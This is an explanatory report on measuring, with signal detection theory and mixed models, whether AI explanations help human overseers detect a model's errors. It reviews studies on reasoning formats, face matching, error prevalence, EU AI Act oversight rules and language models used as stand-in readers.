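z(P) = b₀ + b₁S + b₂E + b₃(S × E) + person effects + item effects

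S is ½ for a wrong output and −½ for a correct one. E is 1 if the person sees an explanation and 0 if not. "Probit" refers to the use of z, which puts the predictions on the same scale as d′. This coding makes each number in the model a quantity from signal detection theory:

| Number | Meaning | Explanation A | Explanation B |
|---|---|---|---|
| b₀ | Criterion without an explanation, with its sign reversed | −0.29 | −0.29 |
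| b₁ | d′ without an explanation | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| b₂ | Change in the criterion, with its sign reversed | 0.59 | 0.29 |
| b₃ | Change in d′ | 0 | 0.59 |

The values for explanations A and B come from the hit and false-alarm rates used earlier. Researchers can check whether an explanation improves sensitivity by looking at b₃ and its margin of error.

The person effects let each participant have their own criterion and d′, so the model doesn't confuse differences in criteria with low sensitivity. It assumes that these values follow bell curves across people and estimates the curves from everyone's data. As Zloteanu and Vuorre (2024), in *A Tutorial for Deception Detection Analysis*, explain, someone with a perfect hit rate needs no correction, because the model draws on what it has estimated about the other participants. In R, a free statistics program, a researcher can write the model for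 two separate groups in one line:

`flagged ~ signal * explanation + (signal | person) + (explanation | item)`

The first part covers b₀ to b₃. The part for people gives each person their own criterion and d′. The part for items lets outputs differ in how suspicious they look and in how much the explanation affects them. If each person works both with and without explanations, the part for people becomes `(signal * explanation | person)`, because the explanation may help some people more than others.

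The bell curve poorly describes groups that split into good and poor performers, so researchers should plot individual scores as well as fit the model. Baer and colleagues' participants with fully faithful heatmaps seemed to split this way. The basic model also assumes that evidence varies equally for wrong and correct outputs. Vuorre shows how to drop that assumption when people give confidence ratings.

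### Items are a sample too

Researchers want to know whether an explanation helps with a model's outputs in general, not just the 20 in their test. Those 20 outputs are a sample, just as the participants are, and another 20 might give a different result. Peh and colleagues cite a long-standing finding from tests of practical work that a person's score depends heavily on which tasks they get.

Ignoring differences in difficulty between outputs can produce false findings. Suppose 50 people judge ten outputs with explanation A and ten different outputs with explanation B. The explanations are equally good, but the outputs differ in difficulty, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points around an average accuracy of 70%. One set of ten will usually be easier than the other. An ordinary test on each person's two scores can't separate that difference from an effect of the explanation, so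 the result will be significant about 45% of the time instead of 5%. With 500 people, this rises to about 80%, because a larger sample gives a more precise estimate of the difference between the two sets of outputs.

Zloteanu and Vuorre's tutorial shows how much uncertainty items can add. Its data simulate an experiment in which 106 people each watched 40 videos and judged whether the speaker was lying, with lies as the signal. Average d′ was 0.00, with an uncertainty interval from −0.35 to 0.38. Treating all 4,240 judgments as independent would have given an interval of only about ±0.08.

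Zloteanu and Vuorre attribute the wide margin to differences between the judges, but differences between the videos are a more likely cause. With 106 judges, a margin that wide would require their d′ values to have a standard deviation of about 1.9, which is hard to believe when the average d′ is zero. Differences between speakers of about 0.6 standard deviations in how dishonest they look would be enough to produce it, because only 20 videos contained lies.

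Using the same items in both conditions removes much of this uncertainty, since a hard item is then hard for both groups. But an explanation can help with some items and not others. If its effect on z(P) has a standard deviation of 0.4 across items, then with ten wrong and ten correct outputs, the change in d′ has a margin of error of about 0.35, however many people take part. Using 40 of each halves the margin, and researchers can give each person a different random selection of the 80.

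Many analyses account for only some of the ways items differ. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) tested models that first identify named concepts in an input and then classify the input from those concepts. Its analysis of 363 people allows some items to be harder than others, but it assumes that each kind of AI support helps by the same amount on every item, so its margins of error may be too narrow.

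Even a small set of items can provide some evidence about items in general. Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, asked 128 people to rate their understanding of charts that explain AI models, with and without text written by a language model. The text raised ratings by 0.35 points on a five-point scale, with gains in all seven scenarios. If the text were equally likely to raise or lower ratings in each scenario, all seven would move in the same direction only about 1.6% of the time. The size of the gain in other scenarios is much less certain, and the ratings measure how well people felt they understood the charts rather than their sensitivity.

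No simple formula gives the right sample size when both people and items vary, but researchers can estimate it by simulating the study. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) used a mixed model fitted to a pilot with 57 people to generate artificial datasets of various sizes. With 300 people, the simulated studies detected the expected effects more than 80% of the time, and the final study included 304.

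A pilot is too small to show reliably how much an explanation helps. Researchers can use it to estimate how much people and items vary, then simulate studies with the smallest gain in d′ that would matter in practice. Estimates of variation can also be wrong. Baer and colleagues planned for a standard deviation of 17.3 points in accuracy and chose groups of about 50, which would have given them an 80% chance of detecting a drop of 8.6 points. But the standard deviation in the group with fully faithful heatmaps was 23.7 points, so the comparison with 85% faithfulness could reliably detect only drops of about 10 points or more.

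### Testing the same people twice

In a within-person design, each participant judges some outputs with an explanation and others without one. Differences in people's skill at spotting errors then add less noise, because each person's skill affects both conditions. If 50 people judge 20 outputs each way, and the gain from the explanation varies between people with a standard deviation of 0.3, the standard error of the average gain is about 0.13. With two separate groups of 25 people, each person judging 40 outputs, it would be 0.17. Separate groups would need about 88 people in total to match the within-person design.

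The main drawback is carry-over. Someone who learns from heatmaps that a model relies on snow will still know it after the heatmaps are removed. Researchers usually have half the participants start with the explanation and the other half without it. This balances out the effects of practice and tiredness, but not what people learn from the explanation.

For example, an explanation might raise d′ by 0.6, and people might keep half of that gain once they stop seeing it. People who start without the explanation show the full difference of 0.6, but those who start with it show a difference of only 0.3. The average is 0.45, so the study underestimates the benefit by a quarter.

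People's criterion may also carry over from one condition to the next. Benk and Miller found that people who received recommendations, with or without explanations, needed less evidence to say "yes" in the test rounds than in training. People who worked alone didn't show this change. If those who received recommendations had then worked alone, they might have kept their lower criterion for a while, which would have hidden part of the recommendations' effect.

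Comparing conditions using only the first half of each person's trials removes carry-over, because nobody has yet changed conditions. If this comparison gives a clearly larger effect than the full data, carry-over is a likely reason. But the comparison uses half the data and is between different people, so it may be too imprecise to show whether carry-over occurred.

A within-person design suits explanations that apply only to the case on screen, such as the reasons for a particular loan decision. Separate groups are safer for explanations that teach a general rule about the model. In either design, each person should see each output only once. In a within-person study, researchers should also show each output with an explanation to some people and without one to others.

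### Showing that an explanation doesn't help

A non-significant result doesn't show that an explanation is useless. Benk and Miller's groups had about 58 people each. Under the assumptions of the earlier table, even if half of their 20 word sets had contained the theme, an explanation would have had to raise d′ by about 0.4 for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting the gain.

To claim that an explanation has no useful benefit, researchers first have to choose the smallest gain that would matter. Suppose they choose a gain of 0.2 in d′. For a reviewer with a d′ of 1.10 and a criterion of 0, that means about three more right answers in every hundred when half the outputs are wrong. Researchers can rule out a gain that large if the upper end of a 90% confidence interval for b₃ is below 0.2. To claim that the explanation does no meaningful harm either, they also check that the lower end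 is above −0.2. Together, the two checks make an equivalence test.

A study needs many people to rule out a small gain. If the explanation has no effect, a study with 40 trials per person needs about 110 people per group for an 80% chance of ruling out a gain of 0.2. Halving that margin to 0.1 roughly quadruples the number of people needed, and variation between items raises it further. Zloteanu and Vuorre used a margin of 0.1 in their example but stressed that it was arbitrary. The 106 judges in that example, divided into three groups, were too few to establish whether the difference was larger than 0.1.

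Researchers should run the equivalence test alongside the usual test for an effect. Baer and colleagues did this with a margin of ten percentage points, and the same pairing gives four possible conclusions about a gain in d′:

| | The study rules out a gain as large as the margin | The study can't rule it out |
|---|---|---|
| The gain is significant | There is a gain, but it is too small to matter | There is a gain, and it may be large enough to matter |
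| The gain isn't significant | There is no gain large enough to matter | Inconclusive |

Researchers have to set the margin before they see the results. Otherwise, they can choose one just large enough to let them claim that an explanation doesn't help.

### What to report and how to read the results

Botella and Suero (2019), in *Recovering the variance of d' from hit and false alarm statistics*, point out that studies sometimes don't report the variance of d′, which makes it hard to combine their results with others. A report on an explanation study should include:

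1. What counted as a signal, and what people had to answer.
2. The number of people, the number of different items, and how many signal and non-signal cases each person judged.
3. The hit rate and false-alarm rate in each condition.
4. The average d′ and c in each condition, their standard deviations across people, and any correction for perfect rates.
5. The changes in d′ and c, with margins of error.
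6. Which effects the model allowed to vary between people and between items.
7. The smallest gain that would matter, and when the researchers chose it.
8. The number of people excluded, and why.
9. The individual judgments, where privacy allows, so that others can fit their own models.

In the table below, "unchanged" means that an equivalence test has ruled out a change large enough to matter. The signal is a wrong output.

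| Sensitivity (d′) | Criterion (c) | What the explanation probably did |
|---|---|---|
| Up | Unchanged | Helped people catch more errors and raise fewer false alarms |
| Up | Down | Helped people tell the cases apart, mostly by catching more errors; the false-alarm rate may not have changed |
| Up | Up | Helped people tell the cases apart, mostly by reducing false alarms |
| Unchanged | Down | Made people flag more outputs of both kinds, as an instruction to be stricter with the model could |
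| Unchanged | Up | Made people accept more outputs of both kinds, so they missed more errors |
| Unchanged | Unchanged | Had no useful effect on this task, although it may have helped with some types of error and hurt with others |
| Down | Any result | Misled or distracted people |
| Too uncertain to tell | Clearly up or down | Changed how readily people flag outputs; its effect on sensitivity is unknown |

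## Testing whether explanations help people catch a model's errors

Many organisations have a person check what an AI proposes, such as a loan refusal or a diagnosis. In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) argue that this oversight works only if the person can reliably detect errors. Laws and guidelines call for oversight because AI systems produce inaccurate and unfair outputs, and overseers can correct only the ones they recognise.

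Langer and colleagues describe this ability in terms of sensitivity and response bias, and expect features of the task, the AI system and the person to affect both. For example, a reviewer with thirty seconds per loan request will probably be less sensitive than one with ten minutes, and a reviewer whose manager complains about every delay will probably need more evidence before flagging anything. An explanation is a feature of the system, so it could change sensitivity, bias or both.

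Langer and colleagues also count unfair outputs as errors, so someone has to choose a standard of fairness before hits and false alarms for unfairness can be defined. If a hiring model selects 30% of male applicants and 20% of female applicants, it fails a standard of equal selection rates but may pass one that compares only equally qualified applicants. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) ask whether a company that uses such a model has to accept its developer's fairness standard.

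Overseers may also be poor at noticing unfairness. In an experiment by the European Commission (2025), personnel and banking professionals from Italy and Germany followed a discriminatory AI's hiring and lending recommendations as often as those of an AI designed to be fair. If the signal is advice from the discriminatory AI, their sensitivity was about zero. But such an AI can still give plenty of fair advice, so people might be better at recognising individual unfair recommendations.

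Detecting errors is only part of oversight. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) lists it as one of three ways to reduce harm, along with taking over when the AI reaches its limits and working with it so well that the pair outperforms either alone. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) says that an overseer needs enough knowledge of the situation, the power to change the outcome, self-control and the right intentions. An explanation can supply some of that knowledge, but a reviewer who has no authority to override the AI can't prevent harm from the errors they spot.

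### What EU law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) explain in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, overseers should be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its outputs correctly, override them and stop the system. They should also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an AI's output.

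These rules were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Union postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety rules.

Article 14 sets no minimum hit rate or sensitivity. Langer, Lazar and Baum describe two ways to check compliance. An auditor can use a checklist to confirm, for example, that there is a stop button and that overseers have had training. Or researchers can test whether overseers actually detect bad outputs. Testing is expensive, and researchers may have to repeat it when the system or the staff change. But overseers with a sensitivity of zero could pass the checklist. A warning about automation bias could also satisfy the checklist even if it only made overseers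 flag more outputs, both good and bad.

### Early evidence from advice and apartment prices

Two studies published in 2021 gave early reasons to doubt that explanations help people catch errors. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues asked people to judge whether reviews of beers and books were positive and to answer questions from a law school entrance exam. People and the AI were about equally accurate on these tasks. The AI's advice improved people's accuracy, but adding explanations did not improve it further. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's advice whether it was right or wrong.

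If wrong advice is the signal, people's criterion for rejecting advice had become stricter, but their sensitivity could have risen or fallen. Suppose that without explanations, people reject 40% of wrong advice and 10% of correct advice, which gives a d′ of 1.03. If explanations lower these rates to 30% and 5%, d′ rises to 1.12. If explanations lower them to 30% and 8%, d′ falls to 0.88. In both cases, people accept more wrong advice and more correct advice.

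In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues had people estimate the prices of New York apartments using a simple model. Some participants could see how the model weighted each feature, such as the number of bathrooms, and others saw only its prediction. People who saw the weights of a model with few features were better at predicting its output. But when the model badly overpriced an unusual apartment, such as a one-bedroom with three bathrooms, people who could see the weights corrected it less. The researchers suspected that the extra information had overloaded them.

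This result looks more like a loss of sensitivity than a change in bias, although the study didn't measure either directly. A general increase in trust probably doesn't explain it, because seeing the weights didn't make people follow the model significantly more closely on ordinary apartments. The result is also good evidence that a forward simulation test can't replace a test of error detection, since the same display made people better at predicting the model's outputs but worse at catching its errors.

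*Humans supervising Artificial intelligence* (2023) used signal detection theory in two online experiments where people checked information that an AI had extracted. What people learned beforehand and the display they used during the task both affected how well they detected errors.

### Six ways to lay out a model's reasoning

In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) compared six formats for a language model's reasoning text. They gave GPT-5 arithmetic problems, logic puzzles and questions that require combining several facts. From 140 candidate problems, they kept 27 that GPT-5 solved correctly in every format. For nine of these, they then planted a single error, either a wrong calculation or a false premise, in some versions of the reasoning.

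The 50 participants, recruited in university classes, each checked one problem's reasoning in all six formats, in random order. Some versions contained a planted error, which is the signal in this test, and others didn't. For each version, participants chose the step they thought was wrong, said there was no error, or said they couldn't tell.

| Format | False alarms | Errors located | Rough d′ |
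|---|---|---|---|
| Step by step | 7.7% | 95.5% | 3.1 |
| A series of smaller problems | 20.8% | 90.5% | 2.1 |
| Step by step, chosen by majority vote from several attempts | 12.5% | 73.2% | 1.8 |
| Direct answer | 12.5% | 60.0% | 1.4 |
| A plan, then its execution | 19.2% | 57.1% | 1.0 |
| A general template, then its application | 17.4% | 52.2% | 1.0 |

The d′ values are rough calculations from the study's published rates, not results it reported, and they count locating the error as a hit. This is stricter than counting flags, because someone who notices that something is wrong but picks the wrong step gets no credit. Someone who flagged a fifth of all versions at random, and picked one of four steps at random each time, would locate 5% of the errors and get a d′ of −0.8 instead of zero. The values are therefore probably lower than a simple yes-or-no question would have produced.

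They are also imprecise. Each person judged each format once, so no format received more than 50 judgments. The false-alarm rates of 7.7% and 20.8% fit two false alarms in 26 correct versions and five in 24. If those are the counts, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about a quarter of the time. The gap in d′ between the step-by-step format and the series of smaller problems is only about 1.3 standard errors. The gap between the step-by-step format and the template is about three standard errors, so it is more likely to be real.

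Participants most often preferred the plan (26%), followed by the step-by-step format and the series of smaller problems (22% each). Lim and colleagues stress that people also rated the series of smaller problems best for locating errors, although it produced the most false alarms. That opinion looks fairly reasonable if we consider both located errors and false alarms, because people located 90.5% of the errors in that format and its d′ is the second highest. The preference for the plan is harder to defend, because people missed or misplaced more than 40% of the errors in it.

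Differences in the materials could explain some of these results. For the questions that combine several facts, the researchers planted errors only in the template and the series of smaller problems, so the mix of errors differed across the six formats. Participants also saw the same problem six times. Someone who had just read a correct version could notice a changed number in the next one without understanding the reasoning.

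### Similarity scores in a face-matching task

*Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) tested a much simpler kind of explanation. Its 75 participants looked at 160 pairs of photographs and decided whether each pair showed the same man or two different men. They always saw an AI's verdict, "match" or "mismatch". For half of the pairs, they also saw the AI's similarity score for the two faces, as a percentage.

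The AI reaches its verdict by comparing this similarity score with a cut-off. The score is therefore a faithful explanation, and it should help people catch errors because it shows which verdicts were close to the cut-off.

Similarity scores raised people's accuracy by only 1.13 percentage points. The whole benefit came from pairs the AI got right. When the AI was wrong, people did slightly worse with the scores, though the difference was not statistically significant.

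On pairs that the AI got right, Kokje and colleagues also found higher sensitivity with the scores. Sensitivity here measured how well people told matching faces from mismatched ones, not how well they spotted the AI's errors. Anyone who follows the AI's verdict more often on these pairs will score higher on that measure, so the result doesn't show that people could judge the advice better.

The same answers can be rescored with a wrong verdict as the signal and a rejection of the verdict as a flag. The odds ratios that Kokje and colleagues report imply the following for a typical participant and a typical pair:

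| What people saw | Wrong verdicts rejected | Correct verdicts rejected | Sensitivity (d′) | Criterion (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 70% | 3.7% | 2.3 | 0.63 |
| Verdict and similarity score | 63% | 2.7% | 2.3 | 0.79 |

On these figures, the scores made people more willing to accept the AI's verdict but no better at recognising its errors. Bansal and colleagues' explanations had a similar effect. The estimate is rough because only six verdicts in each condition were wrong, so sensitivity may still have improved or declined moderately.

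### When errors are rare

In most of these experiments, errors were far more common than they would be in practice. The share of cases that contain a signal, here an error, is called the prevalence, and it greatly affects how likely a case flagged by a reviewer is to contain an error.

Suppose reviewers check 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are wrong, with the hit and false-alarm rates used earlier for explanations A and B:

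| What reviewers see | Errors caught | Correct outputs flagged | Share of flags that are right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 30 | 190 | 14% | 79% |
| Explanation A | 40 | 380 | 10% | 61% |
| Explanation B | 40 | 190 | 17% | 80% |

With explanation A, reviewers catch ten more errors, but they also flag 19 more correct outputs for each extra error they catch. With explanation B, they catch ten more errors without flagging any more correct outputs, though about five in six of their flags are still false. If half of the outputs were wrong, 80% of their flags would be right at the same sensitivity and criterion.

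Accuracy is almost useless here, since a reviewer who approved everything unread would score 95%, well ahead of all three groups.

These calculations assume that people flag at the same rates whatever the prevalence, which is unlikely. In another experiment, Kokje and colleagues varied how often the two photographs showed different men. The 78 participants saw blocks of 40 pairs in which 50%, 10% or 5% were mismatches, but were not told these percentages. In the 10% and 5% blocks, they became considerably more willing to answer "match".

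Overall accuracy didn't change significantly, but that is weak evidence about whether people missed more of the rare cases. The reported estimates imply that a typical participant recognised 87% of mismatches when they made up half of the pairs, 64% when they made up 10% and 87% when they made up 5%. The 10% and 5% blocks contained only four and two mismatches, and the pairs differed between blocks, so the drop to 64% may come from a few hard faces. Kokje and colleagues cite an earlier study by Papesh and Goldinger in which people missed more mismatches when these were rare. Participants in that study got feedback on their answers, which may have taught them to expect matches.

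### How much evidence an overseer should need

A reviewer who becomes readier to accept outputs when errors are rare isn't necessarily being careless. The best criterion depends on the prevalence and on the cost of each mistake. Peh and colleagues give the standard formula for someone checking an AI's work:

β* = [P(correct) / P(wrong)] × [(V_CR + C_FA) / (V_H + C_M)]

V_CR and V_H are the values of a correct rejection and a hit, and C_FA and C_M are the costs of a false alarm and a miss. β measures the strength of the evidence by how many times more likely that evidence would be if the output were wrong than if it were correct. The reviewer should flag an output when β is above β*, because the expected benefit of flagging it then exceeds the expected cost.

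To turn β* into a criterion, divide its natural logarithm by the sensitivity:

c* = ln(β*) / d′

This follows from the two bell curves. At a cut-off k, the logarithm of the ratio of their heights is d′(k − d′/2), and k − d′/2 is c.

The table shows the results of both formulas for a reviewer with a d′ of 1.10 when 50 outputs in 1,000 are wrong. "Cost" here includes the value lost by not making the right decision.

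| Cost of a miss | β* | Best criterion (c*) | Errors caught | Correct outputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same as a false alarm | 19 | 2.7 | 1 | 1 |
| 19 false alarms | 1 | 0 | 35 | 277 |
| 100 false alarms | 0.19 | −1.5 | 49 | 792 |

If both mistakes are equally harmful, this reviewer should approve almost everything. If a miss is 100 times as harmful, they should flag most outputs, and it might be simpler to have an expert check them all. *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists' Trust* gives an example of clearly unequal harm. When a pharmacist checks pills, a false alarm may cause a brief disruption, but a patient may get the wrong drug after a miss.

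Explanation A is worth having only if a miss is more than 19 times as bad as a false alarm, because it adds 19 false alarms for each extra error caught. Explanation B is an improvement however bad misses are relative to false alarms, and reviewers who use it should also adjust their criterion. If misses and false alarms are equally bad, the best criterion falls from 2.7 to about 1.8, and reviewers then catch nine errors with about five false alarms. Reviewers who change their criterion after seeing an explanation may therefore be responding sensibly to better evidence.

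A reviewer with good sensitivity can still reduce accuracy by overriding the AI too readily. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* gives a hypothetical example in which an AI diagnoses 90% of patients correctly and doctors diagnose 80% correctly. Suppose there are two possible diagnoses, and that doctors and the AI make their mistakes independently. A doctor who overrides the AI whenever they disagree will reject 80% of its wrong diagnoses and 20% of its correct ones, which gives a good d′ of 1.68. But in 100 patients, the doctor will fix eight errors and introduce 18, lowering accuracy from 90% to 80%. The doctor should override the AI only when the evidence against its diagnosis is at least nine times as likely if the diagnosis is wrong as if it is correct.

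The best criterion also changes from case to case when reviewers have a warning system, which could be a program or another model. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) points out that a person should use two criteria, a more lenient one when the system gives a warning and a stricter one when it doesn't. Suppose the system warns about 40 of the 50 wrong outputs and 95 of the 950 correct ones. If a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the reviewer's best criterion is about −1.9 for outputs with a warning and 1.4 for the rest. An experiment that reports a single criterion wouldn't show whether people used the warnings well.

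### How well two sources of evidence could work together

Researchers can compare a reviewer's sensitivity with the best that anyone could do with the same information. If two detectors have sensitivities d′₁ and d′₂ and their evidence varies independently, an ideal combination of the two has a sensitivity of

d′ = √(d′₁² + d′₂²)

This follows from adding the two pieces of evidence with weights w₁ and w₂. The weighted sum differs between wrong and correct outputs by w₁d′₁ + w₂d′₂ on average, and its standard deviation is √(w₁² + w₂²). The ratio of the average difference to the standard deviation is largest when each weight is proportional to its detector's sensitivity, and it then equals the formula above.

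Two reviewers who each have a d′ of 1.10 could therefore reach 1.55 together, but only if they tell each other how suspicious each output looks. If they share only yes-or-no answers, each flagging outputs at their usual rate, and the pair flags whatever either of them flags, their joint d′ is about 1.35. The gain is also smaller when the reviewers tend to make the same mistakes. With a correlation of 0.5 between their evidence, the highest d′ they can reach together falls from 1.55 to 1.27, and if they always make the same mistakes, they do no better together than alone.

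By the same formula, an explanation must provide independent evidence with a sensitivity of about 1.3 to raise a reviewer's sensitivity from 1.10 to 1.68, the level reached with explanation B. That is more than the reviewer had to begin with. Even a clear explanation adds nothing if it only repeats what the reviewer can already see.

Face matching shows how far a person and an AI working together can fall short of their best possible accuracy. Kokje and colleagues' AI was right about 93% of the time, and they note that people commonly misjudge 10–20% of face pairs. Someone who is right 85% of the time has a d′ of 2.07, and the AI's is 2.95. Combining independent evidence from both would ideally give a d′ of 3.6 and an accuracy of about 96%. Even someone who saw only the AI's verdict, not the strength of its evidence, could reach about 95% by using the best criterion for each verdict.

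In the experiment where Kokje and colleagues measured this, no group was more accurate on average than the AI alone. Forty of the 94 participants beat the AI in the best condition, so it was possible. The others may have given the AI's verdict too much or too little weight, or people and the AI may have struggled with the same faces. Researchers can separate these causes by testing people without the AI on the same pairs and measuring how much their errors overlap with the AI's.

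### From planted errors to real ones

Planted errors are useful in research because the researchers know exactly where they are. Lim and colleagues planted errors because a model's natural mistakes are hard to control across formats. But a reviewer's sensitivity to planted errors may not reliably predict how many real ones they would catch.

Errors that researchers plant and errors that a model makes itself differ most obviously in how well they fit the surrounding steps. When researchers change one number in a correct solution, the altered step may contradict the steps around it, and a careful reader can notice the contradiction without knowing the answer. When a model makes its own mistake, it usually carries the mistake forward, and the result can be a consistent argument for a wrong conclusion. If the error is an omission, the text may contain nothing incorrect for the reader to find.

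Planted errors also tend to appear in easy problems. The way Lim and colleagues selected problems made the formats comparable, but it removed the problems on which the model was most likely to fail. On those harder problems, reviewers may not know enough to recognise a wrong step.

Rare errors are also harder to catch because people's performance tends to fall during long periods of watching for them. In *Beyond detection rate*, Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) explain that both sensitivity and the criterion can contribute to this decline, and that common tests can't measure them reliably, often because people make too few false alarms. An overseer who meets one error an hour may lose concentration or stop expecting errors. More training might help with the first problem, and occasional planted errors might help with the second. An experiment in which participants check ten outputs, half of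 them wrong, can't detect either problem.

Reasoning text doesn't always include what determined the model's answer, as Lim and colleagues acknowledge, so a reader can find every stated step sound and still approve a wrong output. Ordinary quality control can also leave behind mostly errors that people are bad at noticing, because developers fix the ones that reviewers flag.

Suppose explanation B raises the hit rate to 80% in a test with visible errors, but half of the 50 real errors look exactly like correct outputs. Reviewers will catch 20 of the 25 visible errors but only five of the 25 concealed ones, because they flag 20% of outputs that look correct. Their overall hit rate will be 50% rather than 80%, and their d′ will be 0.84 rather than 1.68. If the explanation makes the concealed errors look more convincing than correct outputs, reviewers will catch even fewer.

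Evidence from more realistic tasks is limited and not very encouraging. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* found signs that physicians have trouble noticing when a diagnostic AI malfunctions. Having them also make their own assessment didn't improve their oversight. The paper suggests that hospitals and developers could look for malfunctions across many cases, which may reveal patterns that can't be seen in a single case.

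Researchers can make their tests more realistic by collecting errors a model made in actual use and having experts establish the right answers. They can also ask someone to plant errors that are hard to find. In both cases, they should report sensitivity separately for each type of error.

Testing people at a realistic error rate takes longer. If one output in 20 is wrong, a person has to check 800 outputs to see 40 errors. Researchers can reduce the checking by measuring sensitivity with equal numbers of wrong and correct outputs, then having some of the same people work through a longer session with few errors. The longer session will give only a rough estimate of each person's sensitivity, but it will show whether they still flag anything after several hours in which nearly every output was correct.

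## Using language models in place of human participants

Even at a minute per output, a person who checks 800 outputs to see 40 errors needs more than 13 hours. A language model can read all 800 in minutes, which is why many researchers now show explanations to models and measure how well the models do.

Using language models in place of human participants can save a lot of time. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) studied whether a model's written reasoning helps a reader judge its answer. One comparison used 21,000 judgments, with three models each judging 200 answers from each of seven other models on each of five question sets. Students in the same project made 16 scored judgments in about 45 to 50 minutes. At that pace, 21,000 judgments would have taken people about 1,000 hours.

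When an organisation has one model check another's work, the checking model is the actual reader of the explanation, and its scores matter in their own right. But when the question is whether people understand an explanation, the model is only a stand-in, and how closely it has to match people depends on the conclusion. A model used to pick the best of five heatmaps only has to rank them as people would. One used to support a claim that an explanation raises people's d′ by 0.5 has to gain as much sensitivity from the explanation as they do. One used to predict how many errors reviewers would let through also has to match their criterion.

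### Ranking features as people do

The best evidence for matching rankings comes from Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*. They studied features, which are patterns of activity that a second network picks out inside a language model. In each trial, readers saw five short texts and had to find the one that did not activate the feature.

Paulo and Belrose were the human raters in their own study, and they were right 65% of the time across 56 features, where guessing gives 20%. Claude Sonnet 3.5 did the same task, and its scores for the features had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the human ones. The study reports separate results for the two raters on only 40 features, with three to five trials each. On those features, the two people's scores correlated at 0.87, and Claude's correlated with theirs at 0.86 and 0.69.

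This is good evidence that Claude can predict which features those two specialists would find easy. The human score for each feature came from only 10 to 20 trials, so its standard error is about 12 percentage points. This noise lowers the measured correlation, so the true agreement may be higher. Lay people might rank the features differently, though.

Claude generally scored lower than the humans, and a correlation doesn't measure such gaps. A model that scored exactly 20 points below people on every feature would correlate perfectly with them. Llama 3.1 8B was right only 27% of the time, but its scores still correlated with the human scores at 0.64. Converting any of these scores to d′ would require the odd-one-out formula, because readers don't know what kind of difference to look for.

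A model can also have biases that people may not share. In another version of the task, all five texts activated the feature, four weakly and one strongly. Llama 3.1 70B found the odd one about 13% of the time, which is worse than the 20% expected from guessing. Paulo and Belrose report no human results for that version. They also used the same kind of example for every feature, so the study can't show whether a model would rank different kinds of explanation the way people do.

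### Explanations that help one reader and mislead another

In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) built an automated system that finds surprising behaviour in a model and tests possible causes by editing the prompt. In one case, the model Gemma misdescribed the range of a short function in 26 of 30 attempts. When the system renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in 1 of 30. Each investigation costs about $1 to $2, so the researchers could collect thousands.

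They used these investigations to train two models to explain their own behaviour. Five other models, from the fairly small Gemma-3-12B to Claude Opus 4.8, then predicted whether particular edits would change that behaviour. Explanations written before the training didn't help any of the five, while those written afterwards helped the weakest models and hurt the strongest, which already predicted well from the conversation alone. The later explanations made confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

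The training appeared to work when tested with the weakest reader and to do harm when tested with the strongest, so a study with only one reader could have reached either conclusion. No people took part, so nobody knows which result applies to people. It may depend on the person, since a programmer could spot the problem with the parameter names without help but a beginner could not.

Another of Karvonen and colleagues' tests shows a change in a model reader's bias. They gave Opus a tool that describes in words what is happening inside the model being explained. With the tool, Opus's accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on edits that changed the behaviour and rose from 74% to 81% on edits that didn't. If an edit that changes the behaviour counts as the signal, d′ was 1.26 without the tool and 1.21 with it, and the criterion rose from 0.02 to 0.27. The tool made Opus more reluctant to predict a change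 and no better at telling which edits mattered. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, however, the same tool reduced the area under the ROC curve from 0.79 to 0.65, so it clearly reduced that reader's sensitivity.

### The same models can support opposite conclusions

Zhu and colleagues compared people and models directly, using 40 answers to competition-style maths problems. Nineteen students judged whether answers were correct, seeing the reasoning for some but not others. Three models judged all 40 answers both with and without the reasoning.

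| Readers | Accuracy, answer only | Accuracy, answer and reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 84% | 81% |
| Models replying at once | 55% | 85% |
| Models allowed to write notes first | 85% | 91% |

Models that replied at once seemed to gain 30 points from the reasoning, while the students gained nothing. That gain is partly a result of how the researchers chose the problems. They selected them so that a model replying at once had misjudged the answer alone on half of them, which fixed the starting accuracy near 50%. The gain would probably have been smaller on randomly chosen problems.

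For their main experiments, Zhu and colleagues chose the settings in which the models agreed best with the students. The models wrote notes first when they saw only the answer, and replied immediately when they also saw the reasoning. Accuracy is 85% in both cases, so the reasoning appears to add nothing. These three models show a large benefit or none depending on whether they can write notes first. Hong and Roth also found that model judges gained far more than people from a model's explanations of its own answers, although part of that gap arose because the judges were free to decline.

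A model reader may also do well without using the explanation. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models could predict the outputs of text classifiers. Even when the readers saw only the task and the category names, they matched more than 70% of the outputs on several datasets. The classifier got half of the test items wrong, so a score of 70% means the readers reproduced at least 40% of its mistakes.

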